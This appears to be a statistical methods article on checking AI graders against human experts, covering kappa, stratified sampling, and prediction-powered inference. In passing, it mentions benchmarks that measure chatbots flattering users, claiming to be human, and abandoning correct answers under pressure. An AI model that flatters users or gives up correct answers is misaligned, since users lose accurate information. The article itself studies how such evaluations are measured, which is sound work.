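*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often chatbots flatter users, claim to have feelings or otherwise encourage attachment. Huang, Zhu and colleagues checked their grader twice, each time with six annotators working in pairs. *Beyond Social Pressure* (Au and Noronha, 2026) tested whether models give up a position when a user attacks it with a philosophical argument. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) studied what models do when a user disputes their answer, and two experts labelled the replies.

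For *RealityTest* (2026), two annotators recorded whether a model admitted to being an AI, claimed to be human or left it unclear. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), Mao used graders to decide whether later astronomy papers had answered automatically generated research questions. A professional annotation team and a non-expert labelled the same questions.

| Subject | Sample | Labelled twice | Grader agrees with a human | Humans agree with each other |
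|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviour, first set | 90 replies, all requirements pooled | 90 | 87% (79% to 92%) | 89% (81% to 94%) |
| Social behaviour, second set | 180 replies, 20 per requirement | 180 | 82% (77% to 87%) | 87% (81% to 91%) |
| Philosophical arguments | 152 replies, stratified by model and outcome | 30 | 78% (70% to 84%) | 70% (52% to 83%) |
| User disagreement, four labels | 320 replies, stratified by model, topic and type of challenge | 100 | 71% (66% to 76%) | 69% (59% to 77%) |
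| Admitting to being an AI | 305 replies, about equal numbers per label | 305 | 93% (90% to 95%) | 94% (90% to 96%) |
| Astronomy questions | 90 questions, stratified by system and label | 90 | kappa 0.17 to 0.26 | kappa 0.17 (0.02 to 0.32) |

The intervals in brackets are calculated from the published figures. In the first two rows, the grader's intervals account for each reply having two labels.

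### 180 comparisons on 90 replies

Huang and colleagues report their first result as 86.7% agreement over 180 comparisons. But there were only 90 replies, and both comparisons on a reply use the same grader verdict, so they are not independent. The two annotators agreed on 80 replies and disagreed on 10. On each of those 10, the grader necessarily matched one annotator and not the other, which accounts for 10 of its 156 agreements. The other 146 must come from 73 replies on which it matched both annotators, which leaves 7 on which it contradicted both.

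The correlation between the two comparisons on a reply is therefore about 0.5, so the 180 comparisons give about as much information as 118 independent ones. Accounting for this widens the interval only slightly, from 81%–91% to 79%–92%.

Huang and colleagues draw a more doubtful conclusion from this figure, that the grader is about as consistent with people as people are with each other. Kappa was 0.71 between the grader and annotators and 0.76 between annotators. The grader's agreement rate with annotators was 2.2 percentage points below the annotators' rate with each other, and the one-sided 95% limit for this shortfall is about 8 points. The grader would therefore pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 10 points but fail one with a margin of 5.

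Kappa for single annotators ranged from 0.43 to 0.86, but each figure comes from 30 replies. The lowest has an interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.80, so it's hard to say whether that annotator judged differently.

Huang and colleagues ran the second study because the first set contained few examples of some requirements. The grader's shortfall doubled to 4.4 points, with a limit of 9. From the first set to the second, agreement between annotators fell by 2 points, while agreement between each of the three graders and the annotators fell by 4 to 9 points. The main grader, Claude Opus 4.6, did worst on deference and flattery, with 70% agreement on each. On flattery, it contradicted both annotators on 5 of the 18 replies where they agreed. This is a serious warning because flattery accounts for more of the benchmark's checks than any other requirement. However, the interval for the 20-point shortfall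 on flattery runs from 41 points below the annotators to 1 point above, and the worst of nine results usually looks worse than it really is.

Together, the two sets support the claim that the grader is within about 10 points of another annotator overall, but they don't support that claim for any single requirement. The benchmark's rankings have additional support, because graders from three companies ranked the models almost identically (correlations of at least 0.96). Its absolute violation rates lack that support because they vary with the grader. Claude Opus 5.5 violated 28.5% of the checks when Claude Opus 4.6 graded it, but 41.2% when GPT-5.4 did.

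Pooling has a much larger effect when a few people supply all the cases. In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), a study of automated marking for programming coursework, two instructors and an AI grader scored 26 questions for each of five students. The grader's kappa was 0.87 with one instructor and 0.84 with the other, compared with 0.77 between the instructors. If scores for the same student had a correlation of only 0.1, the 130 scores would carry about as much information as 37 independent ones. The paper says the sample is too small and nested to establish superiority, and uses the result only to argue that the grader can do a first pass for an instructor to review.

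### A baseline from 30 cases

Au and Noronha had one annotator label all 152 replies and a second label 30 of them. The grader agreed with the first annotator on 118 of the 152 replies, and the annotators agreed with each other on 21 of the 30 they both labeled. On these 30, kappa was 0.395 between the two annotators and ranged from 0.405 to 0.469 for the grader. Au and Noronha infer that most of the grader's errors come from borderline replies rather than a systematic fault.

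That may be right, but 30 replies are too few to establish it. The interval for the annotators' kappa runs from about 0.07 to 0.72. The grader, at 0.51 on the full set, is clearly worse than the annotators if their kappa is near the top of that range, but if it is near the bottom, two people barely agree and nobody could expect more from a grader. The baseline is thus much less certain than the result it is meant to put in context. If exactly one of the grader and the second annotator matched the first annotator on 30% of replies, a non-inferiority test with a margin of 10 points would need about 185 replies labeled by both annotators.

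Au and Noronha also publish the full table of verdicts, which is more informative. The annotator thought the model held its position in 59 replies and gave way in 93. The grader disagreed on 22 of the 59 and 12 of the 93. The difference between 22 and 12 could be chance. If it isn't, the grader overstates the benchmark's main result, which is how often models give way.

The labels do show that the grader performs much better than chance, with a kappa between 0.37 and 0.65. It also rarely makes the gross error of confusing holding firm with giving in completely. It did so in 4 of 152 replies, so the true rate of this error is unlikely to be above 7%.

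### When one of the two humans is not an expert

Mao's human-human baseline covers all 90 questions, each labeled as answered, partially addressed, posed but still open, or not addressed. Agreement was very low, with a kappa of 0.17 between the professional team and the non-expert. Five graders reached kappas between 0.17 and 0.26 with the professional team. Mao concludes that the labels fail validation, not the grader, and proposes showing that people can apply a set of labels consistently before scoring any grader against it.

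This is a sensible rule for new rubrics. Even the upper end of the interval, 0.32, would be too low for either rater's verdicts to serve as a reference. But the comparison doesn't show that two experts would disagree as much. The non-expert's agreement with every other rater, human or model, was at most 0.17. The non-expert also judged that later papers had ignored 9 of the questions, while the professional team counted 24. The data support the claim that the graders match the professional team about as well as this non-expert does, but they don't show whether the graders could replace a second professional.

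In the same study, the two newest graders, from different companies, gave identical labels on 67 of the 90 questions, a kappa of 0.60, but each had a kappa of only 0.21 with the professional team. A team short of experts that checked one grader against the other would have greatly overestimated how well its grader agreed with experts.

Mao also ran a test that needs no expert labels. When the grader saw each question with the papers most relevant to it, it marked the papers as engaging with the question in 74% of cases. When Mao swapped in papers retrieved for a different question, the figure fell to 20%. The grader does respond to the evidence, but it still marks papers as engaging with the question one time in five when they probably don't.

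### Similar kappas on different replies

Alnasser and colleagues sorted replies to a user's challenge into four groups, according to whether the model maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its original claim. Their grader had a kappa of 0.52 with the first expert on 320 replies, and the two experts had a kappa of 0.54 with each other on 100 of these. Alnasser and colleagues call the two values similar and suggest that much of the difficulty comes from the distinction itself.

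The intervals are roughly 0.44 to 0.60 for the grader and 0.41 to 0.67 for the experts, so these two figures alone would allow a substantial gap. The paper also contains evidence of one. The experts agreed with each other on 69 of the 100 replies, and the grader gave the same label on only 31 of those 69 (44.9%). On each of the 31 replies where the experts differed, the grader could match at most one of them. Its average agreement with the experts across the 100 replies was therefore at most 46.5%, compared with 69% between the experts. The gap is more than 22 points, and at least 10 after allowing for sampling error.

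Comparing the kappas hid this because they came from different sets of replies. The grader matched the first expert on at most 62 of the 100 replies with two labels, so it must have matched that expert on at least 75% of the other 220. Either those 100 replies were much harder for the grader or one of the published figures is wrong.

Alnasser and colleagues report the 44.9% and warn readers to be careful with the finer distinctions. When they merge the four labels into two, for whether the model keeps or drops its claim, the grader matches the experts' shared verdict 85.2% of the time. Their finding that models kept their claim, in full or with changes, in about 83% of replies is therefore better supported than the split into 65% maintained and 18% modified. The results on apologies are the best supported, since the grader agreed with the first expert on 97% of replies about whether the model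 had apologised. The validation is weaker support for comparisons between models, because each of the 14 models has only about 23 labelled replies, too few to check whether the grader makes more errors on some models than on others.

The two agreement figures can also use different references. For *ReviewMap* (2026), five people each classified 470 comments from peer reviews. The average kappa between pairs of them was 0.555. Two panels of language models reached 0.633 and 0.686, but they were compared with the most common of the five human labels, which is a less noisy reference than one person's labels. The graders in the Japanese study had the same advantage. The panels also used one category 75 times, compared with 51 in the human reference, so they would overstate how common it is by almost half despite their higher kappas.

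Li and colleagues make a similar comparison for complex medical reasoning. On HealthBench, agreement between grader and physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 in macro-F1, and agreement between physicians from 0.57 to 0.73. They take this as evidence that legitimate disagreement between experts limits how high agreement can go. Such a limit is plausible, but the overlap doesn't show that a grader has reached it, because the ranges could overlap even if the grader did worse than physicians on every kind of case.

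Some teams don't say how large a gap they would tolerate. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a benchmark based on detective cases, tried several prompts for its grader and kept one whose agreement with five human markers it considered "close enough" to the markers' 88.6% agreement with each other. It used the same marks to choose the prompt, so the comparison wasn't an independent check.

### A design that can show equivalence

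*RealityTest* has the best design of the five. Both annotators labelled every reply, so the human baseline is as precise as the grader's result and covers the same cases. The annotators disagreed on 6.2% of the replies, and the grader's kappa of 0.895 corresponds to about 7% disagreement.

If the reference for the grader was one annotator's labels, the estimate is least precise when the grader and the other annotator never differed from the reference on the same reply. Even then, the one-sided limit for the grader's shortfall is about 4 points, so the grader passes with a margin of 5. Disagreement was more common in the social-behaviour study, and at those rates the same margin would require several times as many replies.

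*RealityTest* compared its grader with human labels on about 20 replies per label from each of five models. This overrepresented ambiguous replies, which made up only 20% of the full evaluation. The grader was weakest on these, finding 87% of the replies that people had labelled ambiguous, compared with 94% for the other two labels. A sample with equal numbers per label therefore slightly understates the grader's performance on the full evaluation. Weighting the labels by how often they occur raised the average F1 score from 0.922 to 0.933.

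The choice of cases can matter far more than that. In *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026), a study of how models answer questions when a filter removes some of the text, a human and a grader agreed on 91 of 98 answers in a random sample, or 93%. Agreement fell to 87% on the full set of 119 answers, because the two agreed on only 12 of the 21 outside the random sample. Those answers were hard for people too, since two humans agreed on just 14 of the 24 answers that both had graded. Readers need both percentages, because the 87% understates the grader's performance on typical answers and the 93% doesn't show how often it fails on difficult ones.

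## Choosing which cases experts label

A simple random sample spends most of its labels on cases where the grader and the expert agree anyway. A team that picks difficult cases instead learns more about the grader's mistakes, but gets an agreement rate that is too low for typical work. With stratified sampling, it can label extra hard cases and still estimate agreement on the whole population:

1. Before any expert labels a case, sort all the cases into groups, called strata, by how difficult they are likely to be.
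2. Draw a random sample of a chosen size from each stratum.
3. Calculate the agreement rate in each stratum, then average these rates, weighting each by the stratum's share of all cases.

### Splitting 100 labels between easy and hard cases

Suppose a team has 1,000 cases. The grader agrees with the expert on 95% of the 800 easy ones and 55% of the 200 hard ones, so overall agreement is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 87%. If W is a stratum's share of the cases, p its agreement rate and n its number of labels, the weighted estimate has a standard error of

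√( sum over strata of W² p(1 − p)/n )

The table compares four ways to spend 100 labels.

| Sample | Easy cases | Hard cases | Standard error | Agreement if read without weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 80 | about 20 | 3.4 points | 87% |
| Proportional strata | 80 | 20 | 3.0 points | 87% |
| Neyman allocation | 64 | 36 | 2.7 points | 81% |
| Equal split | 50 | 50 | 2.8 points | 75% |

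Sampling each stratum in proportion to its size helps because it fixes the number of hard cases in the sample. Neyman allocation gives the smallest standard error for a fixed number of labels. It sets each stratum's number of labels in proportion to W√(p(1 − p)), the stratum's share of all cases times the standard deviation of its outcomes. This is 0.8 × 0.218 = 0.174 for the easy cases and 0.2 × 0.497 = 0.099 for the hard ones, so 100 labels would be split into 64 easy cases and 36 hard ones. A simple random sample would need about 151 labels to be as precise, so at 12 minutes per label the team saves about 10 hours.

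The equal split is almost as good if the team applies the weights. Without the weights, the team would report 75% agreement, which is 12 points too low, and collecting more labels would increase its confidence in that figure without correcting the error.

Like the Wald interval, the standard error formula gives a stratum with no disagreements zero uncertainty. A safer method is to draw many agreement rates for each stratum from its beta posterior, add each set of draws across strata using the stratum weights, and take the middle 95% of the totals. If the grader agrees with the expert on 61 of 64 easy cases and 20 of 36 hard ones, this method gives an interval of about 80% to 91%, compared with 82% to 93% from the standard error. The posterior pulls each stratum's estimate slightly towards 50%, so the method suits a few large strata better than many small ones.

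### What predicts a grader's mistakes

Strata help only if they separate cases on which the grader is usually right from cases on which it is often wrong. The simplest way to stratify is by the grader's own verdict. In the running example, the expert confirmed 72 of the grader's 78 "met" verdicts (92%) but only 14 of its 22 "not met" verdicts (64%).

*Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling* (Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues, European Conference on Information Retrieval, 2026) compares how well a model's rating and several measures of confidence predict whether that rating matches the human one. Three open-weight models rated how relevant documents were to search queries. On a scale from 0 (no predictive value) to 1 (perfect prediction), the rating itself scored 0.21 to 0.62, while the probability the model assigned to its rating scored 0.03 to 0.26.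 Adding that probability to the rating improved the prediction slightly.

A grader's stated confidence can be even less useful. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026), a language model judged dice whose true bias was known, and its stated confidence did not predict its actual error. But even inaccurate confidence scores can be used to define strata. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) points out that the weighted estimate is valid however badly calibrated the confidence is, because the experts' labels determine the rate in each stratum. Poor confidence scores make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

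Asking the grader how hard each case is doesn't help much in choosing which cases experts should label. Zhang and Martinez had seven models rate the difficulty of each judgement from 1 to 5, and these ratings correlated with the models' actual error rates at only 0.18 to 0.31. The models rated nearly everything as easy. One put all 250 items in the two lowest levels, and another put 181 of 244 in the lowest.

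A team can run several AI graders and treat the cases they disagree on as hard. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, tested this on five benchmarks with panels of 5 to 17 graders. The chance that a case the panel got wrong had a more divided vote than a case it got right ranged from 52% to 74%, where 50% is no better than guessing. The graders' average confidence did about as well, at 50% to 72%. A score that combined several signals, including whether verdicts changed when the two answers being compared swapped places, reached 63% to 79%.

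Disagreement among graders can't reveal mistakes they all make. On a set of chatbot conversations, the panel was wrong on 34% of all cases and on 25% of the half with the least divided votes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 HealthBench judgements that one grader got wrong. Three other models gave the same wrong verdict 56% of the time, about twice the 28% expected from their general tendencies.

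Such shared errors end up in the "easy" stratum, so that stratum needs a proper sample too. In the example with 1,000 cases, 40 of the 130 disagreements are on easy cases, and a team that labelled only hard cases would miss all 40.

**Borderline scores.** If the grader gives scores between 0 and 1, those near 0.5 may mark the difficult cases. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested giving such cases more labels, using 19 systems that answered questions with cited evidence. They were estimating how often people would find an answer supported, not how often the grader was right, but the sampling problem is the same. They sorted each system's 1,000 answers into ten strata by score and gave more labels to the strata with borderline scores. Compared with labeling each stratum in proportion to its size, this lowered the mean squared error for 13 systems,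 by as much as 49.5%, but raised it for the other 6, by as much as 71.7%. For the system with the largest increase, the method cut the top stratum's labels from 25 to 5. Scores in that stratum were almost 1, but people found only 77% of its answers supported.

Cases can be stratified by topic or type of criterion, which are known in advance and take no extra work to use, but how much this helps varies. The clinical grader that Zhao and colleagues tested agreed with physicians much better on calculations than on the use of evidence, so those would make good strata. Medical specialty would probably be a poor choice for HealthBench, where it made no significant difference to how often physicians disagreed. Kim similarly finds that, for estimates combining expert and grader scores, stratifying helps most when the grader predicts human ratings well on some dimensions and poorly on others.

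For most teams, the grader's verdict is the best feature to stratify on first, with one other feature added if past labels show that it predicts errors. The gain may be modest. In the running example, stratifying by verdict would require about 12% fewer labels to estimate the agreement rate with proportional allocation, and about 18% fewer with Neyman allocation.

### When the guess about difficulty is wrong

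Neyman allocation requires the agreement rate in each stratum, which the team doesn't know before labelling. Small mistakes in the split do little harm. If the 800 easy cases and the 200 hard ones turn out to have the same agreement rate of 87%, the split of 64 and 36 gives a standard error of 3.5 points, compared with 3.4 for a simple random sample. But if the agreement rates are 95% and 55% as expected and the team puts 80 of its 100 labels on the hard cases, the standard error rises to 4.1 points.

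Splitting labels equally across strata is risky when some strata are tiny. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of a model's answers to 8,000 exam questions, with strata based on the model's confidence. With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.6 points for an equal split, 2.5 for a proportional split and 2.4 for Neyman allocation with the true rates. The equal split was worse than a simple random sample, which would have given an error of about 2.8 points. By contrast, in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), which used five strata, equal and proportional splits both reduced the squared error by about 9%. Neyman allocation reduced it by 16% with estimated variation and 17% with the true values.

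Liu and colleagues found that overconfident scores were a large part of the problem. Making the scores more extreme increased the error in 26 of 27 tests, while moving them towards the middle, which usually brought the split closer to proportional, reduced it in 20. A cautious team can therefore start from a proportional split across strata and move only part of the way towards the Neyman split.

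Using a small pilot sample to set the split can bias the estimate if the team then pools the pilot labels with the rest. Suppose the pilot happens to contain no disagreements in one stratum. The team will collect few further labels there, so the pilot result will still largely determine the estimate for that stratum. If the pilot had happened to contain too many disagreements, the team would have collected more labels, which would have diluted the error. When Liu and colleagues let a pilot set the split in this way, the ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time, depending on the system. Labels from earlier, similar work are a safer guide, since the team can fix the split before it draws the new sample.

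### The best split depends on the figure

Neyman allocation minimises the error of the overall rate, but it can leave the estimates for individual strata very imprecise. With 36 labels, the 55% agreement on hard cases has a half-width of about 16 points. Reducing this to 10 points requires about 95 hard-case labels, almost the team's whole budget. A half-width of 5 points for the easy cases requires another 73 labels. A team that wants to make a claim about hard cases has to plan for them separately, just as it would for specificity.

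Estimating specificity requires a different split from estimating the agreement rate. The main uncertainty is how many bad responses the grader passed, and these are among the "met" verdicts. If the team in the running example stratifies by the grader's verdict and labels 78 "met" and 22 "not met" verdicts, the standard error of specificity is about 8.9 points, compared with 10.2 for a simple random sample. With 50 of each, it rises to 10.5, even though the sample contains about 36 responses that the expert failed instead of 20. Most of the extra ones are failures that the grader caught, which add little information about the ones it missed.

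### Kappa from a balanced sample

A sample that changes the mix of verdicts also changes kappa. The earlier grader with 90% sensitivity and specificity has a kappa of 0.43 in a population where the expert passes 95% of responses. Its kappa would be 0.32 in a sample with equal numbers of the grader's "met" and "not met" verdicts, and 0.80 in a sample with equal numbers of the expert's "met" and "not met" verdicts.

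*Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of whether models abandon correct medical answers under pressure, validated its grader on 480 items, half from each of the grader's two verdicts. Chance agreement was therefore 50%, so the kappa of 0.87 corresponds to 93% agreement. If the grader flagged only 10% of replies in normal use, and each verdict was still right 93% of the time, kappa would be about 0.70.

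Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limit in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*. Their benchmark asks models to find equations that describe scientific data, and language models grade the results. To validate three kinds of grading, they drew 135 items for each, 15 from each of nine models, and spread them as evenly as possible over the grader's possible outputs. Five experts labelled every item without seeing the grader's decision. Kappa between the grader and the experts' majority verdict was 0.77 for whether a model had reproduced a published formula from memory and 0.82 for whether an equation was scientifically valid. Weighted kappa was 0.84 for a five-level score of how much of a hidden equation the model had recovered.

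An even spread is a sensible way to check that a grader works across its whole range, and it keeps one common verdict from dominating the result. But as Huang and colleagues note, the figures describe the validation sample, not average agreement over the benchmark's raw output. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) similarly warns that its 300 validation items deliberately covered a wide range of scores, which tends to raise the correlation between graders and people.

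A team can recover the population's kappa by first weighting the cells of the table by how often the grader gives each verdict across all responses. Suppose the team in the running example labels 50 "met" and 50 "not met" verdicts, and the expert confirms 46 of the "met" verdicts and 32 of the "not met" ones. Raw agreement is 78%. The grader also marks 78% of all responses as met, so the weighted agreement is 0.78 × 0.92 + 0.22 × 0.64 = 86%. Applying the same weights to all four cells gives a kappa of 0.58, as before. For a confidence interval, the team can bootstrap within each stratum and reweight each resample.

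### Labelling until the interval is narrow enough

Merlo and colleagues used their strata in a procedure that determines how many labels to collect. It picks a stratum with probability equal to its share of the judgements, then picks a random judgement from that stratum for a person to label. It then updates the weighted estimate and its Wald interval, and stops when the interval's half-width is 0.05 or less. They simulated this with three models on three collections that already had human labels, and repeated each simulation ten times.

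Estimating the average size of the graders' errors took between 451 and 1,534 labels with simple random sampling. Stratifying by the grader's rating alone reduced that number by 12% to 76%. Also using the rating's probability gave the largest reduction, 86%, from 824 labels to 115. These results are for graded relevance scores from fairly small models, whose errors were easy to predict from their ratings.

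The results for kappa were much worse. On two of the collections, stratifying saved at most 20% of the labels. On the third, where more than 85% of the judgements were in a single stratum, it required more labels than simple random sampling, in one case 3,025 instead of 1,298. The estimates were also unreliable. One model's kappa averaged 0.13 over the ten runs when the true value was 0.21, a larger gap than the intended half-width of 0.05.

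Another risk is that the stopping rule, which checks the Wald interval after every label, may stop when the interval happens to be too short. Ten runs per setting are too few to show how often the final intervals contain the true value. A team that uses the rule should set a minimum number of labels for each stratum.

### Metric Match

Unell and colleagues use other language models to choose a representative sample. Their method, Metric Match, works as follows:

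1. Have the grader and several other models score every case.
2. Calculate how well the grader agrees with the other models over all the cases.
3. Draw 20 random subsets of the size the team can afford, and calculate the same agreement in each.
4. Send experts the subset whose figure is closest to the one for all the cases.
5. Report the grader's agreement with the experts on that subset.

This works if subsets that misrepresent the agreement between models also tend to misrepresent the agreement between grader and experts. Errors that the models share weaken this link, and a team needs expert labels to check it.

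Unell and colleagues tested five graders on 15 sets of human ratings from four datasets, with 5 to 50 labels at a time. They measured agreement with four statistics for ordered scores, such as rank correlation, but didn't test agreement rates or kappa. Metric Match's average error was 18.7% lower than that of random selection, and it needed 32.5% fewer labels to reach the same error. Averaged over 40 trials, its error was lower in 84% of the combinations of grader, ratings, statistic and sample size. In a single trial, it beat random selection only 54% of the time, and with 50 labels the two were about even. A team runs the method once, so it should expect a small advantage on average but may still get a worse result than with random selection.

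Metric Match also outperformed stratified sampling, but the stratified samples in that test had equal numbers of cases at each grader score, and the estimates weren't weighted to correct for this. Proper weighting would have made stratified sampling a stronger alternative. In the example with 1,000 cases, Neyman allocation reduces the standard error by 19%, about the same as Metric Match's average gain, and the usual confidence intervals still apply.

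Metric Match has no such interval. Unell and colleagues give up unbiasedness to get a smaller error with few labels, and they focus on the estimate. The ordinary formulas assume a random sample, whereas Metric Match picks the best match out of 20. If the matching works well, an ordinary interval will tend to be too wide. If the matching introduces a bias, the interval may be centred on the wrong value, and this could not be detected from the labelled subset.

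A team could roughly estimate the error by treating one of the other models as the expert. That model's scores are known for every case, so the team can repeat the whole procedure many times and measure how far the estimates fall from the true figure. The range that contains 95% of these errors is a reasonable guide only if experts differ from the grader in much the same way as the stand-in model does. Metric Match is therefore more suitable for quick checks during development, such as whether a new prompt is worth pursuing. A random or weighted stratified sample is safer for a published agreement figure.

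## Combining few expert labels with many grader verdicts

The expert labels that validate a grader can also correct its scores. The goal is then to estimate the pass rate that experts would give if they judged every case. Agreement between the grader and experts matters only because it determines how much the grader's verdicts improve that estimate.

In the running example, the 100 expert labels put this pass rate at 80%, with a standard error of 4.0 percentage points. The grader can judge thousands more cases cheaply, but the pass rate based on its verdicts could be several points off. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two sources in a method now known as PPI. For averages, PPI is the same as the difference estimator that survey statisticians have long used.

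### Correcting the grader's average

Count each "met" as 1 and each "not met" as 0. PPI then takes three steps:

1. Calculate the grader's pass rate on a large pool of cases that have no expert label.
2. On each labelled case, subtract the grader's verdict from the expert's, and average these gaps.
3. Add the average gap to the grader's pass rate.

In the example, the gap is +1 on the 8 responses that the grader wrongly failed, −1 on the 6 that it wrongly passed and 0 on the rest, so it averages +0.02. If the grader passes 78% of the pool, the estimate is 80%, and if it passes 74%, the estimate is 76%.

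The estimate is unbiased because the grader's errors cancel. On average, the first step gives the grader's pass rate in the population, and the second gives the experts' pass rate minus the grader's. Their sum is the experts' pass rate, however bad the grader is. For example, a grader that marks everything as met would pass 100% of the pool and have an average gap of −0.20, which again gives 80%. This holds only if the labelled cases are a random sample from the same population as the pool, which excludes any labels the team used to tune the grader.

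With n labelled cases and N cases in the pool, the variance of the estimate is

(variance of the grader's verdicts) / N + (variance of the gaps) / n

The variance of the gaps is the disagreement rate minus the square of the average gap, here 0.14 − 0.02² = 0.1396. If the pool is very large, the first term is negligible and the standard error is √(0.1396/100), or 3.7 points. The experts' verdicts have a variance of 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16, so the standard error from experts alone is √(0.16/100), or 4.0 points. Adding thousands of grader verdicts therefore reduces the standard error by only about 0.3 points.

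PPI would be less precise here than the expert labels alone if the pool had fewer than about 840 cases, because the grader's verdicts have a variance of 0.78 × 0.22 = 0.1716.

### PPI++ and the weight on the grader

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by giving the grader's verdicts a weight, λ. The estimate becomes

expert pass rate on the labelled cases + λ × (grader's pass rate on the pool − grader's pass rate on the labelled cases)

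The term in brackets shows whether the labelled sample happened to contain unusually good or bad responses, as far as the grader can tell. A weight of 1 gives plain PPI, and a weight of 0 ignores the grader. Any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, and the variance is smallest at

λ = (covariance of expert and grader verdicts) / ((1 + n/N) × variance of the grader's verdicts)

The covariance is the share of cases that the expert and the grader both mark as met, minus the product of their pass rates. In the example it is 0.72 − 0.80 × 0.78 = 0.096. With a very large pool, the best weight is 0.096 / 0.1716 = 0.56.

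The expert confirmed 92% of the grader's "met" verdicts and overruled 36% of its "not met" verdicts, so a response the grader passes is 56 percentage points more likely to satisfy the expert than one it fails. If the share of "met" verdicts is one point lower in the pool than in the labelled sample, the experts' pass rate should be about 0.56 points lower. Plain PPI would lower its estimate by a full point. When the grader passes 74% of the pool, PPI++ estimates 77.8%, compared with 76% for plain PPI.

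| 100 expert labels with | Weight | Standard error | 95% half-width | Expert labels alone that would be as precise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grader | 0 | 4.0 points | 7.8 points | 100 |
| Plain PPI, very large pool | 1 | 3.7 points | 7.3 points | 115 |
| PPI++, very large pool | 0.56 | 3.3 points | 6.4 points | 151 |

In simulations with 10,000 predictions, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic found that PPI++ performed like plain PPI when the predictions were accurate, like the labels alone when they were very noisy, and better than both at noise levels in between. They also estimated deforestation rates from 1,596 satellite observations, labelling some and using the rest as the pool. When they labelled so many that few were left in the pool, plain PPI did worse than the labels alone, and PPI++ did better than either.

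In practice, a team has to estimate the weight from its labels, which the software package ppi_py does by default. This makes the estimate slightly biased in small samples, because the same labels determine both the expert pass rate and the weight. A team with labels from earlier, similar work can avoid this bias by using them to fix the weight beforehand.

### Labels needed fall by the squared correlation

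If ρ is the correlation between the expert's and the grader's verdicts, the variance at the best weight is

(variance of the expert's verdicts / n) × (1 − ρ² × N / (n + N))

With a very large pool, the second factor is 1 − ρ². Without the grader, the same variance would take n / (1 − ρ²) expert labels, so PPI++ needs a fraction ρ² fewer expert labels. The squared correlation is the share of the variation in expert verdicts that the grader's verdicts predict, and the pool accounts for that share, so expert labels only have to account for the rest.

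In the example, ρ is 0.096 / √(0.16 × 0.1716) = 0.58 and ρ² is 0.34, so using the grader reduces the number of expert labels needed by about a third. To estimate the pass rate with a half-width of 5 points, the team would need 246 expert labels without the grader or 164 with PPI++. At 12 minutes per label, the difference is about 16 hours of expert time.

The correlation is almost identical to the kappa of 0.58 calculated earlier. If the expert and the grader both mark a share m of the judgements as met, kappa and the correlation have the same formula:

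(share both mark as met − m²) / (m(1 − m))

A team that knows its grader's kappa can therefore square it to estimate the saving.

| Kappa | Labels saved | 100 labels become worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 9% | 110 |
| 0.50 | 25% | 133 |
| 0.58 | 34% | 151 |
| 0.70 | 49% | 196 |
| 0.80 | 64% | 278 |
| 0.90 | 81% | 526 |

Using a grader with a kappa of 0.70 saves about half the expert labels. The social-behaviour grader that Huang and colleagues checked on 90 replies had a kappa of 0.71, but the interval runs from roughly 0.58 to 0.84, so the true saving could be anywhere from a third to 70%.

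When the grader's and the expert's pass rates differ, kappa is lower than the correlation and the rule understates the saving. The grader described earlier, whose 14 errors were all good responses that it failed, has a kappa of 0.65. The rule therefore gives a saving of 43%, but the grader's correlation with the expert is 0.70 and the real saving is 49%. Its raw average is 14 points too low, yet it is more useful for this purpose than the grader in the running example, whose average is nearly right. This is because PPI++ removes a constant bias, so the saving depends on how well the grader separates good responses from bad ones.

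More sophisticated statistics can't improve much on this. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show that for met-or-not-met verdicts, PPI++ with the best weight has the lowest large-sample variance of any unbiased estimator. They also prove that even plain PPI has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction, which adjusts the grader's rate of "met" verdicts using its sensitivity and specificity. To save more labels, a team needs a better grader or more information about each case.

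### Power with a limited pool

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, turn these variances into sample sizes. Suppose a team wants to detect a difference of Δ between the experts' pass rate and a fixed value, with a two-sided 5% test and 80% power. The standard error must then be no larger than S = Δ / 2.80. If v is the variance of the expert's verdicts, experts alone need v / S² labels. With N graded cases in the pool, PPI++ needs

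n = [ v − S²N + √( (v − S²N)² + 4S²N v(1 − ρ²) ) ] / (2S²)

The team can calculate ρ from the grader's sensitivity and specificity and the experts' pass rate p, without the raw data. The grader's pass rate is sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p), which is 0.78 in the example. The covariance is p × (sensitivity − grader's pass rate) = 0.80 × 0.12 = 0.096.

If the team expects its model's true pass rate to be 80% and must show that it differs from 75%, the standard error has to be 1.8 points or less.

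| Graded cases without expert labels | Expert labels needed |
|---|---|
| None | 503 |
| 500 | 410 |
| 2,000 | 360 |
| 10,000 | 340 |
| Unlimited | 334 |

The first 2,000 grader verdicts reduce the number of expert labels needed by 143, and the next 8,000 reduce it by only 20 more. In simulations with 50 labels, Chen, Guo and Li found that the benefit levelled off at about 10 to 20 unlabelled cases per labelled case.

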